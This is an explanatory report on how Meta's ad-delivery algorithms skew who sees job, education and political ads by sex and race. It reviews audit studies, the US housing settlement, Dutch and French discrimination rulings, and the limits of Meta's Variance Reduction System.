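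If the prediction is wrong and 1.3% of women would have clicked, Meta gets no clicks from women that could correct its estimate, because no woman sees the ad. This is the same selective-labels problem as in the lending example. Only an underestimate persists, because an overestimate would lead Meta to show women the ad, and their responses would correct it.

In real auctions, the results are less extreme because the rival ads change from moment to moment. If the best rival is equally likely to be worth anything from 5 to 15 cents, the job ad wins the auctions for 70% of the men and 50% of the women. With equal numbers of men and women online, 58% of its viewers are men. If the range narrows to between 9 and 13 cents, men make up 75% of the viewers, even though the predictions are the same.

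Competition can also skew who sees an ad when the predictions are equal. Suppose Meta predicts a click rate of 1.2% for everyone, but shops bid more to reach women, so the best rival ad is worth 13 cents for a woman and 11 cents for a man. The job ad, worth 12 cents, again reaches only men. This time the employer could fix the problem by raising its bid from $10 to $11, which would make the ad worth 13.2 cents and win both groups.

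### A neutral ad that reached fewer women

Early experiments found skewed ads on Google but couldn't establish the cause. Sweeney (2013) found that searches for names associated with Black Americans were more likely to bring up ads for a background-check service. Datta and colleagues (2015) found that women were less likely than men to see ads for an executive coaching service.

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) tried to explain such a skew in *Algorithmic Bias?*. They ran a plain Facebook ad with the words "Information about STEM careers" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) in 191 countries, and told Facebook to show it to all adults. Facebook displayed it about 2.5 million times to men and 2.0 million times to women, so 44% of the showings went to women. Women who saw the ad clicked on it more often than men did, at 0.167% against 0.131%, and women made up more than half of Facebook's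 active users in the usage figures that Lambrecht and Tucker collected. This suggests that neither lower interest among women nor a shortage of women on Facebook explains the gap.

Facebook might also have learned local prejudices about women's work. Lambrecht and Tucker compared countries using World Bank data on women's education, employment and legal equality, and found no relation to how many women the ad reached. Two measures were, however, significantly related to the gap between men and women in the total number of times the ad was shown. The gap was larger in countries where more women worked and smaller in countries where more girls went to secondary school.

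The remaining possible explanation was price. Facebook suggested how much advertisers should bid for each kind of viewer, and its suggested bids averaged about 5 cents higher for women. The table shows these bids alongside the ad's delivery, using totals and estimates from the paper.

| Age | Showings to women per 100 to men | Extra suggested bid for women |
|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 87 | 1 cent |
| 25–34 | 75 | 12 cents |
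| 35–44 | 69 | 10 cents |
| 45–54 | 73 | 3 cents |
| 55 and over | 82 | 8 cents |

The price of advertising to women matches how much they missed out on seeing the ads reasonably well, but not closely. Women aged 25 to 44 were the most expensive to reach and missed out badly, but women aged 45 to 54 missed out almost as much at a much smaller premium. The price estimates for single age groups are also imprecise.

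Lambrecht and Tucker's data from an online retailer suggest why advertising to women costs more. Women who clicked on the retailer's ads were more likely than men to put something in their shopping basket, so retailers can afford to pay more to reach them. An employer that bids the same amount for everyone then loses more of the auctions for women. The STEM campaign would have lost the more expensive auctions in this way, which would explain why it paid almost exactly the same amount, about 12 cents, for a click from either sex.

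They repeated the test in the United States on three other services. Women made up 44% of the audience on Twitter, 41% on Google's display network (excluding people of unknown gender) and 14% on Instagram. Instagram was the exception on clicks. Men there clicked about twice as often as women, so prediction may have added to the effect of price.

Lambrecht and Tucker call their price explanation suggestive, since they could not see the auctions and did not randomize anything. Their case against the interest explanation is also incomplete, because the click rates come only from people Facebook chose to show the ad. If Facebook chose a smaller share of women, selected for being likely to click, their click rate would overstate how interested women are in general. Suppose every man has a 1% chance of clicking, while one woman in ten has a 2% chance and the rest have 0.5%. A platform that shows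 the ad to anyone above 0.9% will reach all the men and a tenth of the women. Those women will click twice as often as the men, although the average woman is less interested than the average man.

An advertiser who noticed the problem could not easily correct it. Lambrecht and Tucker tried to run separate campaigns for men and women so that they could show the ad to equal numbers of each, but Facebook rejected the ad because its anti-discrimination rules forbade aiming a job ad at one sex. They also doubt that publishing the algorithm would have helped, because inspectors would have found only a program that kept advertisers' costs down.

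### Invisible pictures

Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested the effect of spending directly by running identical Facebook ads for the same audience with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55% of the people reached with very low budgets, but fewer than 45% with high budgets. Because the ads differed only in budget, this is much firmer evidence than the suggested bids that budget alone can change who sees an ad.

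Ali and colleagues found that an ad's content strongly affected who saw it. With the same budget and neutral targeting, more than 75% of the people who saw an ad for bodybuilding were men, and more than 90% of those who saw an ad for cosmetics were women. The researchers then reduced both ads to a web link and added the other parts back one at a time. The links alone reached audiences that were 48% and 40% male, respectively. Adding the headline and text made little difference, but adding the picture restored nearly all of the skew.

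The skew was there from the start, so Facebook did not learn it from the first few viewers, for instance from men ignoring the cosmetics ad. When the researchers swapped the two pictures after six hours, the audiences almost completely reversed within a short time, and no change in how often men and women clicked could account for it.

Researchers tested whether Facebook's software was analyzing the pictures in ads by making ten images 98% transparent, five stereotypically aimed at men and five at women. Users saw only a white square, but the file still contained the whole image. When the ads were aimed at all American users, the audience was roughly 60% men for the "male" images and about 45% men for the "female" ones. The invisible images reached nearly the same audiences as the visible originals. Users couldn't have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook must have classified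 the images automatically and predicted who would be interested.

Ali and colleagues then advertised eleven kinds of real job. They used five pictures for each, four showing a Black or white man or woman and one with no people, and ran all the ads during the same 24 hours with the same target audience and budget. The lumber ads reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white in the most extreme case. The audience for supermarket cashier ads was 85% female, and the audience for taxi driver ads was 75% Black. Every ad faced the same competition from other advertisers, so competition alone can't explain such large differences.

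The figures for race need more care than those for sex because Facebook reports viewers' sex and region but not their race. The researchers therefore took names from North Carolina's voter records, which do list race, and chose white voters from some regions and Black voters from others, so that a viewer's region indicated their race. With this method, a regional difference in taste could look like a racial one. The researchers guarded against this for a set of housing ads by rerunning them with the regions swapped, and the audiences still ranged from 51% to more than 72% Black. They showed all the job ads to a single audience, without the swap.

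### Pizza and groceries

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, designed an experiment to rule out differences in qualifications as an explanation for a skewed audience. A platform could otherwise defend showing a lumber job ad mostly to men by saying that more men are qualified for it. This defense matters legally as well as statistically, because American law allows employers to select for genuine qualifications.

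The researchers used a paired-ad audit, which runs two matched ads for the same audience at the same time and compares who sees each. The two jobs in a pair required similar qualifications, but women made up a larger share of the workforce at one employer or in its industry.

| Job | Fewer women on staff | More women on staff |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's, pizza (2%) | Instacart, groceries (over 50%) |
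| Software engineer | Nvidia (19%) | Netflix (35%) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (18% across car dealers) | Reeds Jewelers (62% across jewelry stores) |

A person who can deliver pizza can also deliver groceries, so if the platform considered only qualifications, the two driver ads should have reached the same mix of men and women. The comparison therefore doesn't require the audience to be half women, or the researchers to know how many women were online that day. The ads showed logos or offices instead of people, to avoid the effect that Ali and colleagues had found with pictures.

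Imana and colleagues ran each pair of job ads on three different audiences in February 2021. On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a significant gender skew in the same direction as the companies' existing workforces. For example, Instacart's ad reached proportionally more women than Domino's, and Netflix's reached proportionally more than Nvidia's.

The researchers had asked Facebook to find people likely to apply, so one could argue that the advertiser had requested the skew. They therefore ran the ads again with the "reach" setting, which asks Facebook to show an ad to as many people as possible. The gaps shrank, but seven of the nine remained significant. An employer can therefore remove some of the skew by choosing a different setting, but not all of it.

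On LinkedIn, only one of nine comparisons was statistically significant, and only barely. With nine tests at the usual 5% level, there is about a 37% chance of getting at least one significant result by luck. Imana and colleagues concluded that they had not found skew there, which is a weaker claim than that LinkedIn has none. LinkedIn doesn't report viewers' sex, so the researchers had to infer it from each viewer's county, and LinkedIn withheld the county for 31% to 44% of viewers in the trials they tabulated. In one trial, women made up 49% of the identifiable viewers of the Domino's ad and 54% of those of the Instacart ad. With so few viewers, the margin of error on that difference is about 6.5 points, so the trial could have missed a modest skew.

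When auditors have to guess which group people belong to, their errors can systematically hide skew. Suppose an auditor assigns 20% of the men and 20% of the women to the wrong sex. An audience that is 60% women will then look 56% women, while one that is 50% women will still look 50%, so a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 6. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2025) shows that such errors can make an audit miss real skew, and proposes a correction based on the estimated error rates. The correction would let auditors work outside the few American states whose voter records list race.

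However, men and women who are equally qualified for a job may not be equally interested in it. Women may prefer Instacart for reasons unrelated to their qualifications, such as the hours or the chance of meeting women colleagues, in which case Facebook's predictions could be accurate. The experiment shows, as intended, that qualifications don't account for the skew, but it can't show that Facebook's predictions were wrong.

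### Beyond the United States and beyond jobs

For *Automated discrimination* (2020), the European non-profit AlgorithmWatch advertised six kinds of job, from truck driver to nurse, in Germany, Poland, France, Spain and Switzerland. It used the masculine form of every job title, which might discourage women but can't explain differences between the jobs. Imana and colleagues describe the results as a replication of the American findings on Facebook.

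Global Witness, an international campaign group, ran similar tests in Britain and then elsewhere. Across Britain, France, Ireland, the Netherlands, India and South Africa, 90.9% of the people who saw an ad for a mechanic were men and 78.6% of those who saw one for a preschool teacher were women, according to Ekklesia, a British news site. In the Netherlands, women were 97% of those who saw an ad for a receptionist, and men were 79% of those who saw one for a chef. The Dutch results contributed to a ruling against Meta in February 2025, as Dotto (2025) reported in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*.

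The pattern varied by country. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary of a CNN report on the tests, women were the majority of viewers of a psychologist ad in Europe and South Africa but only 39% in India. A pilot ad went overwhelmingly to men in most places but had a more balanced audience in South Africa. Facebook may have learned different stereotypes in different countries, but the Indian figure could also reflect who uses Facebook there. If women made up less than 39% of the users who could have been shown the psychologist ad, it was skewed toward them. The best evidence from these tests is therefore the difference between jobs within the same country.

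*Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) applied the paired-ad method to American colleges. Black students make up 25% of enrollment at for-profit colleges and 14% at public ones. The difference matters because research has linked for-profit colleges to lower earnings and more student loan defaults. The researchers matched three for-profit colleges with three public ones that also offered online degrees and admitted about half of their applicants or more. They advertised each pair to equal numbers of Black and white voters in North Carolina, then swapped the regions as a check.

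With neutral pictures, the for-profit ad reached a larger share of Black users in all six tests, and the difference was significant in five. The gap was 7 points in one test of Strayer University against Colorado State, and 11 points in a test with pictures like those the colleges use. In that test, the for-profit ad showed a Black student and the public college's ad showed a white student. Another comparison included colleges that had faced legal scrutiny over their recruitment. The audience for an ad for one of them, DeVry University, was 52% Black, compared with 44% for Colorado State's ad.

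As with Instacart, some of this could reflect real interest, since Black users might be more familiar with a college that has recruited heavily among them. Imana and colleagues tried to limit this effect by avoiding elite colleges and advertising outside the colleges' home areas, but acknowledge that they couldn't control for everything. Their ads ran between April 2023 and April 2024, while Meta was introducing its correction for housing, job and credit ads, but not for education ads.

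The largest study by number of ads concerns politics. In *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media*, Bär, Corso and colleagues (2026) collected more than 110,000 ads that parties and candidates in 25 countries ran on Facebook and Instagram before the 2024 European elections. Among ads that did not target either sex, those from populist parties reached a larger share of men, after adjusting for content, timing, age targeting and country. The men's share of the audience minus the women's share was 6.2 percentage points higher, which means the men's share itself was about 3 points higher (for example, 53.1% instead of 50%). Compared with centrist ads, far-right ads leaned toward men by a similar amount, and far-left ads leaned toward women.

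Bär and colleagues did not run an experiment, and they make no causal claim. They could see whether a party had targeted by age or sex, but not whether it had targeted by interests, and a party that aims its ads at football fans will reach more men even if Meta does nothing to skew delivery. They also classified the text of each ad only by whether its tone was positive, neutral or negative, so an ad about childcare and an ad about border control could look the same in the data. The study adds breadth to the American experiments, but it can't separate the effects of the platform's choices from those of the parties' choices.

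### Price, prediction and users' own behavior

Few people now dispute that ad delivery can be skewed, but there is disagreement about why. Facebook responded to the 2021 audit by telling The Intercept (2021) that its system tries to show people "ads they will be most interested in". The Intercept added that the audit could not establish why the skew arises, because the algorithm is secret.

There is good evidence that price affects who sees an ad, but its effect is limited. In Ali and colleagues' budget experiment, it shifted the audience's gender balance by about ten percentage points. If women cost more to reach, price can only push an audience toward men, so it can't explain a cashier ad whose audience was 85% women. It also can't explain why swapping two pictures would reverse the skew.

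Price may still have played some part in the paired-ad results, although Imana and colleagues describe the method as controlling for market effects. In the earlier auction example, the best rival ad is worth 13 cents for a woman and 11 cents for a man. Suppose two job ads each bid $10, and Meta predicts a click rate of 1.2% for the first and 1.4% for the second, for men and women alike. The first ad is worth 12 cents and reaches only men, while the second is worth 14 cents and reaches everyone. The audiences differ by sex because one ad is more attractive overall and women cost more to reach. This could explain the 2021 results only if the employer with more women had the more attractive ad in all three pairs. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that Meta's predictions differed by sex.

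The transparent pictures are the clearest evidence for prediction, because they show that Facebook's software used an ad's content to select who saw it before anyone had responded. They don't show where the software's associations came from. The likely source is engagement by earlier users, since Facebook told advertisers that it showed ads to people who were likely to respond. In that case, users' behavior shaped the platform's predictions, and both contributed to who saw the ads.

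*Race Discrimination in Internet Advertising* (Sehgal and Svirsky, 2024) offers provisional evidence on the users' step. The researchers ran Instagram ads for wedding photographers with pictures of lighter- or darker-skinned models, and counted likes. Because any two photographs differ in more than skin color, the researchers ran each one at full size and cropped to make the skin more prominent. At full size, 18.4% of viewers liked the pictures of lighter-skinned models and 18.3% liked those of darker-skinned models. After cropping, the figures were 30.8% and 24.1%.

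Meta chose who saw each picture, though, and the audiences differed greatly. Women were 84% of the viewers of the full-size pictures of lighter-skinned models and 39% of the viewers of the cropped versions. Allowing for viewers' age and sex reduced the penalty for darker skin only slightly, from 6.4 to 5.6 points. Sehgal and Svirsky also ran 1,200 ads at once, and Meta warned that it could not optimize delivery properly for so many. The penalty remained but fell to 1.6 points. They took this as a sign that users' preferences contributed to the penalty even without Meta's optimization. The size of the drop suggests that Meta's choice of audience may also have contributed a good deal, although people liked all the pictures less often in that run.

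They then tested a Meta tool that moves an advertiser's money toward whichever ad performs better. With the tool off, the two groups of pictures received equal shares of about $249. With it on, the pictures of lighter-skinned models received 64% of the money. This large difference in spending went with a modest difference in likes. In the main experiment, 23.1% of viewers had liked the lighter-skinned pictures and 20.7% the darker-skinned ones. The result resembles the bias amplification in the auction example. But the researchers had not planned this test in advance, and the tool also favored the full-size pictures, which people liked less, so likes can't have been the only factor. The experiment also concerns whose face appears in an ad rather than who is shown a job ad.

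It is not known whether Meta's predictions about men and women are correct. Even accurate predictions could lead to unlawful discrimination. Better data could correct mistaken ones, but if the predictions are accurate, somebody has to decide that equal access matters more than clicks. To test the predictions, Meta would have to show a job ad to randomly chosen men and women and compare their responses. If the click rates were 1.2% and 1.0%, a reliable test would need about 43,000 people of each sex. Most of the ads in the paired audits reached between a few hundred and several thousand people, and outside researchers can't make the platform choose viewers at random.

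### Whether the skew grows

These experiments show that platforms have delivered job ads to skewed audiences even when the targeting was neutral. None of them shows the skew growing from one round of learning to the next.

Ali and colleagues followed their ads for hours and found most of the skew at the beginning, as one would expect if the system had already learned its associations. This resembles the image-labeling experiments, where the first round of training caused most of the harm. The study did not measure how the associations developed over the preceding years. Lambrecht and Tucker report only one total for each campaign, which cannot show change over time. Sehgal and Svirsky's budget tool responds to results as they come in, so it is the closest to a feedback loop in this group, but they report only the final division of the money, not whether the division kept widening.

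In the paired audits, Imana and colleagues generally used a fresh audience for each test so that Facebook could not apply what it had learned from the previous one. This makes each measurement cleaner, but it prevents the series from revealing a feedback loop. Bär and colleagues suggest that early engagement by men could steer later political ads toward men, which would plausibly explain their results, but they did not measure this effect.

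Comparing the studies by date doesn't help either, because they used different ads and audiences, and Meta has changed its delivery system since the first of them. A proper test would run the same pair of ads every month for a year or more, alongside a second group of users whose clicks never entered Meta's training data. Only Meta could set up the second group.

The auction example also suggests that a growing skew may be the wrong thing to look for. The job ad in that example reached no women from the first day, so the skew could not increase, and the loop did harm by preserving the mistake. In an audit, a loop of that kind would look like a skew that stays the same year after year.

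## Rulings against Meta and the test of its correction

Outside researchers can measure who saw an ad, but they can't make Meta explain the result, as a legal case sometimes can. In European discrimination cases, complainants need only enough evidence to raise a presumption of discrimination, and the company then has to show that none occurred. This rule suits ad delivery because the company holds nearly all the data. The paired audits didn't establish how much of the skew came from prices, Meta's predictions or users' own tastes. If the company offers no good explanation, a regulator can rule against it without settling that question.

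For the same reason, a ruling is weaker evidence about the algorithm than it may appear. Meta can lose because it failed to answer, without anyone learning how the algorithm selects an audience. Researchers can often learn more from Meta's admissions during the case and the data it agrees to hand over than from the ruling.

The cases also differ greatly in legal force:

| Date | Step | Force |
|---|---|---|
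| 2019 | Settlement with American civil rights groups over ad targeting | Binding by agreement, with no finding of discrimination |
| June 2022 | Settlement with the US Justice Department over delivery of housing ads | Enforceable by a court, with no finding of discrimination |
| December 2022 | Charge by Real Women in Trucking | None, since it only asks a federal agency to investigate |
| September 2023 | California appeal ruling in *Liapes v. Facebook* | Binding, but only on whether the case could continue |
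| February 2025 | Dutch Opinion 2025-17 | Finding of discrimination, not binding |
| October 2025 | French decision 2025-182 | Finding of discrimination with a recommendation, not binding |

Of these, only the Dutch and French steps include a finding that Meta discriminated, and neither body can force Meta to change anything.

### From targeting to delivery in the United States

Early complaints in the United States concerned advertisers' choices. The investigative newsroom ProPublica reported in 2016 that Facebook let advertisers exclude users by race, and in 2018 that it let employers show job ads only to men. Facebook settled with the National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups in 2019, and stopped letting advertisers target housing, job and credit ads by age, sex or postcode. Facebook applied these limits first in the United States and later in Canada and the European Union, according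 to *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an October 2026 interview by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı.

Facebook also had a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers. After the settlement it offered a special version for housing, job and credit ads that ignored age, sex and postcode. An audit by Sapiezynski and colleagues found that demographic bias persisted, according to Imana and colleagues' 2025 evaluation of Meta's later correction. Ignoring these details has the same problem as deleting a column from the data, because a list of existing customers still contains many proxies for sex and race.

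In 2022, the Justice Department turned to ad delivery. It alleged that Meta (formerly Facebook) broke the Fair Housing Act both by using protected characteristics in its algorithms (disparate treatment) and through the algorithms' effects (disparate impact). Meta settled and agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which brings an ad's actual audience closer to its eligible one. The settlement covers only housing, but Meta voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit ads.

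The Justice Department announced the system's targets in January 2023 and said court oversight would end on June 27, 2026. Unless the court extended oversight, the targets no longer bind Meta. The Fair Housing Act still applies, but Meta would be as free to weaken VRS for housing ads as it has always been for job ads.

*Liapes* concerns insurance, which neither settlement covered. Samantha Liapes, a Facebook user in California, sued the company, alleging that it withheld insurance ads from her because of her age and sex. A trial judge dismissed the case, but the state's Court of Appeal revived it in 2023. It held that her allegations, if true, could amount to intentional discrimination under California's civil rights law. It also rejected Facebook's defense under Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what other people post. Meta later planned to apply VRS to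 insurance and financial ads from January 2025.

The main American complaint about job ads, Gupta Wessler's *Real Women in Trucking v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2022), alleges systemic discrimination by sex and age. A law firm sent the 44-page charge to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission on behalf of an organization of women truck drivers. According to Gupta Wessler's website, the charge relies on Meta's own figures for ads that real employers ran. Such ads are closer to ordinary practice than a researcher's test ads, but they make it harder to assign blame, because an employer may have chosen wording or pictures that appeal to one sex.

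### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and to review existing court judgments that rest on the theory. In September the Commission moved to close pending charges that relied on disparate impact alone.

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so the order could not repeal it. A complainant can still sue after the Commission closes the charge. But a private lawsuit is a poor replacement for an investigation, because the Commission can demand a company's records at the outset, while a private plaintiff usually has to defeat a motion to dismiss first. *Liapes* is less exposed to the order because it rests on state law.

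The order also does not affect claims of disparate treatment. If Meta's software uses a person's sex to decide whether to show a job ad, a plaintiff can argue that the company treated people differently because of their sex, regardless of the statistics on effects. The software's inputs have therefore become more important in American cases, and Meta addressed them at a hearing in the Netherlands.

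### The Dutch opinion

Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organization, filed a complaint against Meta with the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights in 2023. According to KVIA, it was one of four complaints based on Global Witness's tests, some of them from the French organization Fondation des Femmes. The Dutch evidence included an ad for mechanics that Facebook showed to men 96% of the time, according to *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta* by Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that acted for both groups.

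The Institute issued Opinion 2025-17 on February 18, 2025. According to Prakken d'Oliveira's summary, the Institute based its reasoning on the Dutch General Equal Treatment Act, which forbids sex discrimination by anyone who provides a service. Showing job ads to Facebook users is a service, so the ban applies to Meta's Irish subsidiary, which runs the ads in Europe. The test results were enough to raise a presumption of indirect discrimination, which Meta did not rebut. The Institute added that Meta must monitor how much stereotyping its algorithm produces and take measures to neutralize it, and that Meta hadn't shown that it did so.

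MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that Meta acknowledged that data on gender can be part of the algorithm, and did not refute the claim that this could promote stereotyping. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann, went further, telling Anadolu Ajansı that Meta accepted at the hearing that age, interests, location and gender all help to determine who sees which ad. Bannor was on the winning side, so MediaLaws' more limited account is safer to rely on. Even that account adds to the experimental evidence. The invisible pictures had shown that Facebook's software analyzes an ad's content, but outsiders could not tell whether it also used a viewer's recorded sex or only proxies for it.

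The opinion also describes a risk of feedback. The Institute reasoned that because the algorithm learns from clicks, a biased profile of users can form and reinforce stereotypes if nobody monitors it. Global Witness ran each ad for about a week and compared jobs with one another, so its results could support a finding of skew, but not a finding that the skew grows over time.

Global Witness had also found that some age groups saw certain ads more than others did. The Institute made no finding of age discrimination, so an uneven audience was apparently not enough by itself to establish it.

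Meta has responded publicly that it doesn't let advertisers target job ads by gender. Dotto quotes a 2023 statement to that effect and reports that the targeting limits cover more than 40 European countries and territories. The statement does not address the complaint, which concerned the people Meta chose after an advertiser had asked it to show the ad to everyone. Meta also argued in the proceedings that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it, but the Institute ruled anyway. Because the Institute's opinions are not binding, the complainants would have to ask a Dutch court to enforce the duty, and Meta could raise the jurisdiction argument again there. In the October 2026 interview Bannor called the opinion a precedent, but the article mentions no change to the algorithm and no later court case.

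### The French decision

The French case proceeded similarly before the Défenseur des droits, an independent state authority that handles discrimination complaints. Its *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026) summarizes decision 2025-182 without naming the company. The complainants had run several job ads. The platform showed one for an early childhood care job to an audience that was 94% women, and one for a pilot to an audience that was 85% men. The Défenseur concluded that these figures, together with research on algorithmic discrimination, raised a presumption of indirect sex discrimination.

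The summary is more specific about who loses than the accounts of the Dutch opinion are. Men and women each miss openings in jobs done mostly by the other sex. Women may lose more if the jobs they don't see pay better.

According to HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*, the decision of October 10, 2025 found that Meta's system "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender". That is close to the definition of direct discrimination, yet the Défenseur classed it as indirect. The classification affects the defense Meta could offer in court, because direct discrimination is much harder to justify. It also meant the Défenseur did not have to prove what the algorithm takes as input.

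The Défenseur recommended that Meta's Irish company and Facebook France take measures to make job advertising non-discriminatory within three months. NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm* names both companies as the recipients. Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reported that Meta rejected the decision on November 4.

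The three-month deadline passed in January 2026. If a company ignores a recommendation, the Défenseur des droits can order it to act by a set date. If the company ignores that order too, the Défenseur can publish a special report naming it in the government's official journal. Neither step forces compliance, but the Défenseur can also submit its analysis to a court hearing a related case. The annual report, published in April 2026, describes the decision but mentions no change by Meta and no order to act.

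### How the correction works

Neither European body told Meta how to fix its algorithm, but the American settlement set a numerical standard. Imana and colleagues describe that standard and Meta's method for meeting it.

The standard counts impressions, meaning the number of times people see an ad, and compares two shares for each group. The eligible ratio starts with everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta in the past 30 days. It is the group's share of all the ad impressions those people received in that time, from any advertiser. The delivery ratio is the group's share of the impressions for the ad in question. The settlement's "variance", which has little to do with the statistical term, is then:

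variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Suppose the eligible audience for a job ad contains 600 women who each saw 100 ads of any kind in the past month, and 400 men who each saw 150. Each sex received 60,000 impressions, so the eligible ratio is 50% for each. If 400 of the job ad's first 1,000 impressions go to women and 600 to men, the variance is ½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 10%. Moving 100 impressions from men to women would reduce it to zero. Women would then receive half of the impressions, although they are 60% of the audience, because the baseline gives more weight to people who see more ads.

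For gender, Meta uses what people report about themselves. It estimates race from surnames and postcodes and sorts people into four groups: African American, Hispanic, white and other. The settlement then sets the percentage of housing ads that must stay within each limit. For ads with at least 1,000 impressions, the targets are:

| | Variance of 10% or less | Variance of 5% or less |
|---|---|---|
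| Gender | 91.7% of ads | 84.5% of ads |
| Estimated race | 81.0% of ads | 61.0% of ads |

Meta described VRS in a white paper and an academic paper, both from 2023, which Imana and colleagues summarize. While an ad is running, the system regularly measures its variance. A machine-learning module then raises or lowers the advertiser's bid for each potential viewer. According to Meta, the module never receives the viewer's gender or race. It receives a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest variance measurement, and is trained on past data to pick the adjustment likely to bring the audience closer to the baseline. A numerical summary of a person's behavior can still contain proxies for gender and race, and the module could hardly correct the audience's makeup without them.

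Meta also adds random noise to the measurements so that nobody can work out an individual's estimated race, though it concedes that this makes the measurements less precise. It hasn't disclosed how much noise it adds. Imana and colleagues question whether the noise is needed, because anyone who knows a person's surname and postcode can estimate their race with the same public formula.

### What the targets leave out

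Because the targets count impressions, Meta could meet them without reaching more people. Imana and colleagues give the example of an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. Men and women receive equal numbers of impressions, so with an even baseline the variance is zero. Imana and colleagues recommend measuring reach instead, the number of different people who see the ad.

The targets also give every ad the same weight, whether it had 1,000 impressions or a million. Meta may leave 19% of the larger housing ads above the 10% limit for race, and nothing in the settlement prevents those from being the biggest campaigns. To estimate how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues used about 33,000 American political ads from 2024, for which Meta publishes figures. The largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions. If Meta exempted ads at random, only 19% of impressions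 would escape the correction. The researchers have no evidence that Meta favors large advertisers, and housing campaigns may vary less in size than political ones, but no one could rule it out from the compliance figures alone.

Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checks Meta's compliance. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent. Every four months Guidehouse receives totals for each housing ad, recalculates the variance and compares the results with the targets. It runs no ads and has no access to Meta's internal data, so it can catch arithmetic errors more easily than errors in the underlying counts. It also receives no information about what the correction costs advertisers.

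### Running the same ad with and without VRS

Imana and colleagues carried out the first fully independent test. Meta's rules require advertisers to declare housing ads, so the researchers could not openly run one without VRS. Instead, they ran paired copies of ads for other things and declared one copy in each pair as housing, which turns VRS on. The six ads were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial service. Each was run in three pairs to measure race and three to measure gender, for 36 pairs in all. Every ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget, and each audience came from a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters balanced by race and sex.

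Without VRS, variance by race exceeded 10% in all 18 tests. With it, variance fell below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The gender tests are less informative, because 15 of the 18 ads already had variance below 5% without VRS.

These results may be circular. Outsiders can't see Meta's eligible ratios, so the researchers estimated them by averaging the audiences of the ads that ran with VRS, which came to 42% Black and 58% white. Ads with VRS will tend to look close to a baseline calculated from those same ads. But a separate check gave nearly the same ratio. When the researchers uploaded their voter lists, Meta found accounts for more of the white voters than the Black ones, and the people it matched were about 43% Black and 57% white. This agreement makes it likely that VRS was steering toward the eligible audience.

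Inferring race from region is a smaller weakness. Earlier audits swapped the regions to rule out local differences in taste, but this one skipped that step to save money. Such differences would probably not disappear whenever VRS was on, so they are unlikely to explain the main result.

### Fewer people for the same money

VRS reduced the number of people an ad reached by 9.82% on average and raised the cost of reaching a thousand people by 12.02%. These are largely the same finding, since reaching 9.8% fewer people for $20 makes each person about 11% more expensive to reach. The two copies of an ad ran on different audiences so that they wouldn't bid against each other. Competition from other advertisers could explain some of the difference within any single pair, but such chance differences should mostly cancel out over 36 pairs.

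The loss of reach raises the problem of leveling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off. In the earlier auction example with varying rival ads, the job ad reached 70% of the men and 50% of the women. VRS could raise the bid for women by a fifth, and 70% of each group would see the ad if the budget lasted. Or it could cut the bid for men by a sixth, and 50% of each group would see the ad. Both changes bring the variance to zero if the baseline is even, but the second doesn't show the ad to any more women.

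Leveling down was common in six tests of the hair-product ad, which Meta would otherwise have shown mostly to Black women. Both groups lost viewers in four of the tests. In another, one group lost many viewers and the other did not gain a corresponding number. This hardly matters for a hair product, but the settlement has no rule against the same outcome for an apartment ad.

Leveling down would also do little to correct Meta's predictions, because showing a job ad to fewer men produces no new information about women. Nobody outside Meta has tested whether VRS changes later predictions, and ads that run for a single day could not show whether it does.

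### Weaker results for job ads

The researchers then declared the hair-product ad as an employment ad or a credit ad, for which Meta applies VRS voluntarily:

| How they declared the ad | Black share of the audience |
|---|---|
| No declaration (VRS off) | 60–65% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

With an estimated baseline of 42%, the employment and credit versions stayed well above the 10% limit. VRS seems to have moved the audience slightly in the right direction, but much less than for housing. Meta has published no targets for these categories, so the results violate no commitment that anyone could check. The evidence comes from one ad on three audiences and concerns only race, and a real job ad might produce different results. Still, it is a reason not to cite Meta's compliance with the housing settlement as proof that it has fixed job advertising.

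### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues also tried a much simpler correction, splitting the $20 into separate $5 campaigns for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In another 36 comparisons, this nearly always reached more people than VRS did in every group they measured (Black, white, female and male), and at a lower cost per person.

The comparison is with VRS, so it doesn't show that balanced delivery costs no more than uncorrected delivery. The researchers also acknowledge that equal spending doesn't guarantee equal audiences. If reaching a thousand women costs $12 and reaching a thousand men costs $8, spending $10 on each group reaches about 830 women and 1,250 men. To reach equal numbers, whoever splits the budget has to know the prices or adjust the split as the campaign runs.

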